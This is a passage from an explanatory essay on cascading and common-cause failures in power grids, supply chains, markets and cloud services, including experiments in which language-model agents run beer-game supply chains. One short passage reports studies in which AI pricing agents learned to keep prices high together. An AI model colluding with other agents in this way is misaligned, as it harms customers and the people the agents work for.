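A cascade that eventually destroys every node can look mild for a while. If the accident destroys 40 per cent of nodes, the working share falls to 53 per cent in the first round, then to 43, 39 and 36. It is still 27 per cent after ten rounds and 11 per cent after fourteen, and the fifteenth round destroys the rest. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, suggest that a small, well-placed repair during the slow middle stage might stop the cascade.

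The result depends heavily on the assumption that every node needs a partner. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version in which some nodes can work alone, for example because a computer centre has an emergency generator. The collapse is still sudden when 80 per cent of nodes depend on a partner, but at 10 per cent it becomes gradual, as in a single network. Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they offer less protection here because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

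### When links help

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link between the two networks can only do harm. Real companies and grid operators usually build links because they expect support from the other network. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) includes that benefit by adapting a model in which grains of sand represent load.

In the model used by Brummitt and colleagues, grains fall one at a time on random nodes. Each node can hold as many grains as it has links. When it has more, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. A small fraction of the moving grains disappears, so the system never fills up. The main simulation has two networks of 2,000 nodes, with three links per node inside each network. Each node has some probability of a link to the other network, and the researchers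 call this probability interconnectivity. They dropped two million grains and counted the cascades that toppled more than half of one network.

Raising interconnectivity from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut one network's chance of such a cascade by 70 per cent, because the other network usually absorbed the extra load. (The main text gives the starting value as 0.001.) Above about 0.075 the risk rose again, because load that had left one network could return more easily. Each new link also raised the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the system held more load that could later spread in a cascade.

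The level of interconnectivity that was best for one network was not the best for both together. As interconnectivity rose, the largest cascades across the whole system grew fairly modestly. To find out why, Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with links between the networks instead of adding new ones. The largest cascades then hardly grew, so the extra load that came with added links was mainly responsible for the growth. The related *Sandpile Cascades on Interacting Tree-Like Networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2018) concludes that an operator who wants to protect one network should add links between the networks, while somebody who wants to prevent disasters that hit both should remove them.

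When two networks are unequal, no single level of interconnectivity is best for both. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the weaker one did best at an interconnectivity of about 0.05 and the stronger at about 0.3. Each owner also has a reason to build more capacity than its neighbour. The simulations included the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. A few links between these grids also reduced the largest cascades in an individual grid.

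### Needing a neighbour and sharing its load

The two models disagree mainly because they describe different kinds of connection. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a node depends on its partner, so the link between them can only transmit failure. In the sandpile model, nodes share load, and a neighbour with spare capacity can stop the cascade. A toppled node also resumes working immediately, whereas a failed node in Buldyrev and colleagues' model never recovers. Valdez and colleagues add that the order of failures affects the outcome when nodes share load, but not when they only depend on each other. They warn that such simplified models show possible mechanisms and don't predict how a particular system will behave.

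Two connected power grids share load, so the sandpile model fits them better, although it doesn't follow the laws of electric current. A factory depends on its grid, and a second cable from the same grid won't help in a general blackout. Supplies of parts and materials can involve either dependence or load sharing. If the gear factory has only one source of steel, it stops when its stock runs out, much as in Buldyrev and colleagues' model but with a delay. If several steelworks can make the same steel, a closure moves orders to the others, which may cope or may fall behind in turn. Data links can also be of either kind. Some controllers can't run without a distant server, while internet traffic can usually take another route.

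### Italy, 28 September 2003

At 3 a.m. on 28 September 2003, Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from the association that then coordinated continental Europe's grid operators, describes how the blackout began. At 03:01 a Swiss line carrying 86 per cent of its maximum load heated up, sagged and discharged into a tree. Its load moved to other lines, including a second Swiss line, which was soon at about 110 per cent. The second line could withstand the overload for roughly 15 minutes, but the operators didn't know this.

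Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordination centre telephoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but the reduction wasn't enough. At 03:25 the second line also discharged into a tree. Twelve seconds later the remaining connections had tripped, and Italy's grid was isolated. Power plants inside the country began shutting down, and the system collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. RFE/RL (2003) reported that some 57 million people were without electricity. Most of the north had power again before eight in the morning and Sicily by 21:40, with the last customer reconnected after 18 hours and 12 minutes.

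This blackout looks much more like a cascade of load than a failure passing between power and communication networks, although the rest of Europe absorbed its side of the shock and kept running. UCTE's four main reasons were the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the overload, the instability inside Italy, and the way the line owners dealt with trees. None of them involves a loss of communications. Havlin and colleagues do attribute the blackout to the coupling between Italy's power and communication networks, but the map they use to illustrate this shows a simulation with assumed dependencies. In it, each computer server depends on the nearest power station, and failures pass back and forth between the two networks.

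The case also only partly supports Perrow. The trigger was ordinary and the grid had met its safety standard beforehand. JRC, the European Commission's research service, found the same pattern in other large blackouts, where a trivial first event combined with several other problems. But the interaction was hardly mysterious, since the same two Swiss lines had failed together in September 2000. France, Switzerland and Italy then agreed to warn each other by fax, but the one Swiss operator on duty sent none. Italy could also have stopped its pumped-storage plants, which were using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, blamed Italy's slow reaction and argued that UCTE's interim findings had identified only the trigger. Whoever was more at fault, people had 24 minutes to act before the coupling became too tight for them to intervene.

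### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The operators in Spain had much less time. Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current grid carries *reactive power*, which moves back and forth and strongly affects voltage. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, which Spanish and French operators damped by connecting more power lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. These measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

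Shortly after 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada switched off, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces in the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected, in an amplifying feedback loop. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost load at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

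ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to several factors. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 on comparable lines in Portugal, which left little or no margin before generators could disconnect. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less. Shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand, and 42 per cent of the reactor capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of these reactors during the earlier oscillations because the voltage was too low at the time.

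This blackout fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident better than Italy's does. A sensible fix for one problem helped create another, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* notes that grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of the small rooftop solar systems that disconnected. The automatic emergency plans worked as intended, but their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers helps, and not for excessive voltage. Still, the investigators' simulations suggest that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the collapse, which is a reason not to treat it as inevitable.

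Neither network model contains this mechanism. The sandpile model comes closer because it tracks a quantity that the remaining nodes must absorb, but its nodes never lose capacity just when their neighbours need it. The mutual dependence in Buldyrev and colleagues' model appeared later, during the recovery. Voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power plants, which slowed the effort to restore the electricity that communications needed. Portugal had its grid back by 00:22 the next day, and the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 07:00.

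The blackout also reached the internet, where the two kinds of connection combine. In *SPARC*, Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) studied exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other. Data centres in Spain and Portugal kept running on backup power, but traffic at four major exchanges fell by 33 to 70 per cent. The industry standard requires 12 hours of backup fuel. Parts of Spain had no grid power for 16 hours, so a site there with only the minimum fuel and no deliveries would have shut down before power returned.

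Shreedhar and colleagues linked 552 European internet facilities to the substations that probably feed them and simulated grid failures. Losing the 5 per cent of substations most central to the grid directly cut power to only 0.1 per cent of exchange sites. Once the grid had split into separate islands, between 9 and 52 per cent of exchange sites lost power, depending on which islands kept working. Traffic can move elsewhere, but it mostly goes to nearby sites that often depend on the same grid. A second route therefore offers much less protection than it appears to on a map that shows only the internet.

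### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

A deliberate attack started the stoppage at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, but most of the damage outside the company spread through its links with other organisations. At the end of August 2025 the company discovered intruders in its computer systems and shut the systems down to contain the attack. Its factories stopped on 1 September and began a phased restart on 8 October, and production returned to normal around mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit body that grades such events, estimated that the attack cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Official statistics show that British vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6 per cent in September.

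The failure mostly spread from customer to supplier. A firm that made seats or brackets had power, materials and working machines, but nobody to take delivery. A bigger stock of parts would not have helped, because what suppliers needed was cash. Some small ones had only enough for a few weeks and began laying off staff. Suppliers needed the carmaker's orders and the carmaker needed their parts, which resembles the mutual dependence in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. If enough suppliers had gone bankrupt, the carmaker could have repaired its computers and still been unable to build cars.

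Outside money weakened that loop. In late September the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company, which began paying some suppliers in advance in October. Other carmakers kept working, so suppliers with several customers could keep operating at a reduced rate, much as a partly dependent network shrinks gradually instead of collapsing.

A power grid can fail in seconds and recover in a day, while a car factory that has days or weeks to respond may need more than two months to recover. In Spain and Portugal, recovery also relied on outside help. Spanish operators tried and failed to restart several regions from their own power plants, so they had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas, and France and Morocco supplied power across the borders. A cascade large enough to cause a global catastrophe would leave far fewer working systems nearby to restart from, so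 recovery would probably take longer than it did in these cases.

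## How automatic decision-makers amplify each other's actions

A tree set off the Italian blackout, and hackers stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories. Automatic systems can also do damage when nothing has broken and nobody has attacked, because each one responds to what the others have just done.

### The $23 million book

In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for at least $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes the pattern a biologist found by watching the two prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

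Each full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, doubling it about every three days. Early in the watch, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds later, on 18 April, the price peaked at $23,698,655.93, about 6.7 times as high. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Climbing from $134.97 to the peak at the same pace would take 51 rounds, so it's possible that nobody at either company had looked at the price for seven weeks.

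Both rules made commercial sense. Eisen guesses that profnath owned a copy and wanted to undercut everyone else slightly. The other seller probably had no copy, and needed a margin to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. Either program would have changed its price once and then stopped if its rival's price had been fixed. The prices spiralled upwards because each program reacted to the other and the product of their two price multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook's markup had been below about 0.17 per cent, both prices would have drifted down instead.

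A customer could refuse to pay $23 million, but the hypothetical mill's purchasing software, which orders replacement gears without human approval, might pay any asking price unless someone had set a maximum.

### Gain and delay

Engineers call the strength of a response its *gain*. In an amplifying loop like the booksellers', a gain above 1 makes the change larger on every trip round the loop. A damping loop can also go wrong if it responds too strongly to old information.

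Suppose the ore bin above the mill holds 10 tonnes too much, and every hour the controller removes the whole excess shown by its sensor. If the reading is current, the excess is gone after one hour. If the reading is an hour old, the excess runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and keeps repeating, because the controller keeps correcting a problem it has already solved. If the reading is two hours old, the excess runs 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40, and the swings keep growing.

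The controller can make up for the delay by correcting only a fraction *g* of the reported gap. With readings *d* hours old, the excess *e* follows

*e*(*t*+1) = *e*(*t*) − *g* × *e*(*t*−*d*)

and the swings die out only if *g* is less than 2cos(π*d*/(2*d*+1)). That limit is 1 for readings one hour old, about 0.62 at two hours and about 0.35 at four.

Suppose two companies each install a controller on the same bin, and each controller corrects half of a two-hour-old gap. Half is below the limit of 0.62, so either controller would pass a test on its own. Together they correct the whole gap, which is above the limit, so the bin's level swings further every time.

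### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Chilton, a commissioner of the US futures regulator, said in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that investors in American markets were nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

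*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the afternoon from records of every trade in the contract. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell quickly and hold very little, were among the first buyers. Sixteen such accounts had made up about a third of all trading on the three previous days, but their combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts. They could not take on a large part of the 75,000 contracts, so they began to sell as well.

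Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3 per cent. With few outside buyers left, the fast programs traded among themselves. According to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, almost half of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

This churning created a feedback loop. Kyle points out in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the fund's program set its selling speed by trading volume, so it sold faster when the other programs passed the same contracts back and forth. A simplified calculation shows roughly how strong the effect is. If each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within a minute, those trades cause the program to sell another 0.09*k* contracts in the next minute. Each round of these extra sales is larger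 than the last only if *k* is above 11. But even at *k* = 5, the program ends up selling 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, times as fast as other trading alone would have made it sell.

By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, and the price steadied when trading resumed. The contract had lost 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4 per cent in the next 23. Meanwhile the fall had reached the stock market, partly because some traders who bought cheap futures sold shares at the same moment. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those a few minutes earlier.

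Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues argue that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In the journal version of their study, they add that these traders' pattern of trading didn't change as prices fell. The market could no longer absorb their usual trading. Market manipulation may also have contributed. American prosecutors later charged a British trader with it, partly over large orders that he placed shortly before the crash and planned to cancel.

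Most prices were back near their earlier level by 3:08. They could recover that quickly because a trader can reverse a financial deal within seconds. Goods take weeks to make and move, so a loop that runs through factories is slower. People have more time to notice it, but it leaves behind shortages and unwanted stock.

### The beer game

The *bullwhip effect* is the growth of swings in orders as they pass from the shop back to the factory and its suppliers. Business schools have demonstrated it since the 1960s with the beer game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player decides how much to order from the next company up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players can't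 talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Everyone pays for stock on the shelf and for orders they can't yet fill.

A simplified run shows how the swings grow even if nobody panics. Customers buy 4 cases a week and then switch permanently to 8. Each order takes a week to reach the next company. Each company uses the latest order it received as its forecast, and orders enough to replace what it has just sold and keep one week's worth of sales in stock or on the way.

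| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 68 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The retailer orders 12 cases in week 2, of which 8 replace sales and 4 raise its stock to the new level. The wholesaler can't tell these apart, so it treats 12 as the new weekly demand and orders 20. The initial increase doubles at every level, from 4 extra cases at the shop to 64 at the factory, which then stands idle for five weeks. If deliveries were slower and each company kept two weeks' worth of stock, the increase would triple at every level and reach 324 cases.

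In this example, a data link would solve most of the problem. If all four companies could see what customers buy and set their stocks by it, the factory's busiest week would be 12 cases instead of 68. So the links between the invented warehouse, gear factory and steelworks could make their orders steadier, while the smaller stocks make a stoppage more dangerous.

Human players usually do worse than these simple rules because many forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received. They see an empty shelf, order again, and do the same a week later. Other causes in real companies include ordering in large batches, buying ahead of price rises, and asking for more than they need when a supplier is rationing.

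### Language models take over the ordering

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents built on language models. Each agent ran one company for 25 weeks, and the researchers repeated the game 30 times with the same customer demand and instructions. They compared the results with those of more than 100 students in 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Earlier models had roughly twice the students' costs. Newer models that reason step by step did much better, with GPT-5 mini cutting costs by 33 per cent and Qwen-3 4B, a small model, by 77 per cent. With spending limits, better instructions and information about customer demand, the saving reached 80 per cent.

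These averages conceal large differences between runs. GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Long and colleagues call the underlying problem *agent bullwhip*. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a company's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much the order for the same company in the same week varies between games that should be identical. If *q* is that order, its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) has two parts:

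Var(*q*) = variance caused by changes in customer demand + variance that remains when demand is fixed

Sharing information about customers mainly affects the first part. To isolate the second, the researchers made customers buy exactly 4 cases every week. The retailer's orders differed only modestly from game to game, but the differences grew at each company further up the chain and as the weeks went by. If an agent orders slightly too much in week 3, its stocks are different in week 6, and its supplier has already reacted to the order.

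The instability remained when the researchers asked the model 10 or 100 times per decision and took the most common answer, which should have helped if randomness alone were the cause. They conclude that the agents had no stable method of keeping stock. Like people, the agents overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods already on the way.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games under varied demand, compared the costs, and made the model more likely to repeat decisions from the cheaper games. One shared model learned from all four companies' experience, but afterwards each copy again saw only its own company's situation. Capping the agents' total spending was the simpler remedy, and it stops an agent with empty shelves from placing an enormous order.

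| Agents | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared retraining | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

(In another test in the same paper, a budget limit saved this model only 3 per cent.)

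The result most relevant to linked industry is that the chain performed worse than with no retraining when the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone. Independent firms would find this kind of training easiest, because they rarely disclose their costs to each other. As in Elliott and colleagues' model, where firms underinvest in their supply relationships, optimizing each firm separately doesn't improve the whole system.

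People do not always order more steadily than AI agents. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran DeepSeek and GPT agents through 20-period games, 32 times per set-up, and compared them with two groups of human players. The agents also produced a bullwhip effect, but the average variance of their orders was between 29 and 58, against 1,148 and 8,434 for the human groups. The medians were much closer, so the gap comes mainly from a few human players who placed huge orders. The agents' orders became steadier when they could see stocks elsewhere in the chain, whereas Long and colleagues found that stock data often made the swings worse. Whether sharing this data helps seems to depend on the model using it.

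### Identical games, different results

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three newer but small models in a different game, with 12 periods, limits on cash and truck space, and customers who went elsewhere if a company couldn't fill their order. In half of the games, a fire stopped the supplier for three periods. The variance of the models' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. Variance squares every deviation, so the typical swing in orders was about 3 to 5 times the swing in demand at the retailer and 4 to 13 times at the supplier. A textbook ordering formula also amplified the variance, by 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier. A program that just passed on each order it received barely amplified demand except during the fire.

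Much of the agents' amplification came from ordering in bursts. One retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0, even though large orders were no cheaper per unit. This hardly affected customers, since every model filled at least 94 per cent of customer orders in every game.

Amar then repeated some games with the same model, instructions and customers. With the model GPT-6 Luna, the variance ratio at the supplier was 8 in one run and 134 in the other. The fire seemed to make little difference to the factory's orders in the first set of runs, but seemed to multiply their variance by six in the second. The games used only three demand patterns per condition, which is too few to establish how a particular model responds to a fire, and Amar doesn't claim otherwise.

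In the first round, DeepSeek reached its output limit before answering in 22 of its 288 decisions, and the game software treated each missing answer as an order for zero. Real ordering systems could make the same mistake, and a supplier that receives an order for zero can't tell whether the customer has enough stock or its ordering program has crashed.

### A warning that raised costs

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The supply chain ran from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four companies received a warning that a typhoon had a 50 per cent chance of closing the port. An update on day 15 either raised the chance to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30 per cent, and the port then either stayed open or closed for three days.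 The researchers ran each model on ten patterns of customer demand, with and without the warnings.

A three-day port closure deprives the importer of about 12 units of supply, so if the chance of a closure is 50 per cent, the expected shortage is 6 units. A simple ordering rule did best when only the importer added extra units, and added 3, half the expected shortage. The warnings then saved a little money. In all four chains run by language models, the warnings raised the average cost, by 17, 26, 62 and 169, compared with the simple rule's normal cost of about 593. Only the two largest increases, for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were unlikely to be due to chance. On average, the warnings didn't help any of these chains even when the port really closed.

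In three of the four chains, companies that didn't depend directly on the port also stocked up, and their orders could pull goods out of the importer's warehouse just before it lost its supply. Under the simple rule, too, the warnings made almost no difference to cost when only the importer stocked up by the full expected shortage, but cost rose by about 63 when all four companies did. Sonnet's chain lost the most, and its importer's unfilled orders tripled. Its agents counted at most 27 per cent of the goods already on their way, compared with 34 per cent for the people in a classic beer game experiment.

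The same study also provides the best evidence that language models do not always amplify changes in demand. In normal weather, orders in all four chains varied less than customer demand at every level. The Opus and Sonnet chains needed larger stocks to stay this steady, and the four chains cost between 4 and 77 per cent more than the simple rule. The study tested only ten demand patterns and one wording of the instructions, which is too few to rank the models, but its results suggest that a chain can order steadily for weeks and then overreact when every company reads the same alarming message.

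### From simulated goods to real ones

In these games, the agents did badly without any conflict of interest. Joo and colleagues even told theirs to minimise the cost of the whole chain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The bullwhip effect is miscoordination, since everyone would be better off with steadier orders. Real companies add conflict, for example when two factories bid for the last available steel. They might also add collusion, as Amar cites studies in which pricing agents learned to keep prices high together. No agent in MANGO Arena proposed a secret payment, but the game had no way to make one, and the screening covered only certain keywords.

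Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make such failures more likely, including network effects, destabilising dynamics and selection pressures. Selection could matter in a shortage. If suppliers ration goods in proportion to orders, the company whose software exaggerates its orders most gets the most goods, and its competitors have a reason to do the same.

None of the experiments moved real goods. They had one product and four companies in a line, and lasted between 12 and 40 periods. Amar and Joo and colleagues set their models to reason only briefly, but Jiang and colleagues also tested large reasoning models, which still produced a bullwhip effect. The games probably exaggerate the danger in one way, because no manager could phone to question an order that looked absurd. They also leave out things that could make it worse, such as bankruptcies, thousands of products that share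 the same trucks, and loops like the one in which the mill needs a gear made from its own ore.

Physical limits also restrain a real supply chain. A factory that can make 20 cases a week can't make 68, however large the order. But it will ration its output, and customers may respond by ordering even more. The resulting shortage would threaten lives only if the goods were vital and stocks ran out before it ended.

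Evidence from companies that have handed their buying and scheduling to software would be more useful than another game. Long and colleagues note that most uses of language models in supply chains so far give one model a narrow task, such as forecasting demand. A company using a model this way can measure how good its forecasts are, but it can't learn from them what will happen once its suppliers and customers also let software decide their orders.

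## How shared software, suppliers and AI models make failures simultaneous

In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier, model or update. They can all stop in the same minute, whereas a cascade passes from one company to the next and somebody may stop it on the way. A common-cause failure can do large-scale harm because the shared fault may also disable the neighbouring systems needed for a restart. Spain, for example, used electricity from France and Morocco to help restart its grid after the April 2025 blackout.

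### The beta factor

Suppose two pumps cool the main bearing at the hypothetical mill, and either can do the job alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unavailable when needed. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But the same technician services both and may fit the same wrong seal in each, so the actual chance is higher.

The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. If each unit fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of its failures comes from causes that hit both units, then

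P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. The mill therefore loses both pumps about 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the simple calculation suggests. A third pump hardly helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that two pumps both fail | Chance that three pumps all fail |
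|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The model is somewhat too gloomy about the third pump, because it assumes that a common cause always disables every unit.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a common cause into a *root cause*, here the wrong seal, and a *coupling factor* that exposes both pumps to it, here the technician. Other coupling factors include the same design, software, procedures or location. Engineers often estimate *β* with a checklist of such factors. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) uses 20 per cent for poorly separated equipment and 50 per cent for a stress test. Rausand and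 Lundteigen report criticism that the standard's scores seem arbitrary, so 10 per cent is a reasonable guess for two pumps in one building rather than a measurement. There is no standard checklist for two companies that rent the same scheduling software.

### Three stoppages without an attacker

On 27 August 2023, Toyota carried out routine maintenance on the servers that process its parts orders. Staff deleted and reorganised data, the disks ran out of space, and the system stopped. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way. Toyota had to halt 28 assembly lines at all 14 of its Japanese plants, according to TechRadar's *Toyota suffered a major outage after its servers ran out of storage*. Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'* cites an estimate that these plants make about a third of Toyota's cars. Engineers moved the data to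 a larger server on 29 August, and the plants reopened the next day. The maintenance error had closed the same 14 plants that a cyberattack closed in February 2022.

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which watches a company's computers for signs of attack and regularly receives files of new detection rules. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file that crashed Windows computers, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules that had 21 fields when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The first rule that needed it made the computer read past the end of its data. The tests had missed the mistake for the same reason, because their rules also accepted anything in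 that field. The program that checked new files missed it too, because it was written to expect 21 values.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to repair each computer by hand unless their company could automate the work. Ten days after the outage, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights before it returned to normal on 25 July, while other airlines recovered faster.

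Customers could choose to run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, so that new faults would reach others first. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), this didn't protect them because the choice covered the software but not the rule files, which had no staged release. The fault did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows computers that were offline during the 78 minutes.

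In the third case, the backups helped cause the failure. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and many of its services rely on a database called DynamoDB. One program plans which network addresses lead to the database, and three copies of a second program, in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. Any copy can do the job if the others fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies interfered with each other on 19 October 2025. One copy, running unusually late, replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the plan that had just been put into effect. This removed every address for the database in northern Virginia and left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair.

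The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then the system that manages AWS's servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them. Engineers had no established procedure for that situation. Most services were back to normal by 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after the failure began. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users lost access to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Snapchat, the payment service Venmo and many others. A factory that kept Perplexity as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once.

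The outage also affected regions outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one type of login could not get into Redshift, another AWS database, because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency all had outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the government and the companies found no sign of a link or a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused its outage. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. A fault in the FAA's own network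 grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. Large organisations have outages all year round, so several will sometimes fall in the same week by chance.

AI contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations were hurrying to patch them. Clayton said some systems, including the NSA's, did "not come back up" after the patching. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance.

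A flaw in a widely used programming language makes thousands of organisations change their software in the same few weeks, so failed updates that would otherwise be spread over a year come close together. A cautious company can wait to see whether a patch harms others, which would have helped against CrowdStrike's faulty file, but it stays open to attack while it waits. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, which makes waiting more dangerous.

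### Different AI models, the same mistakes

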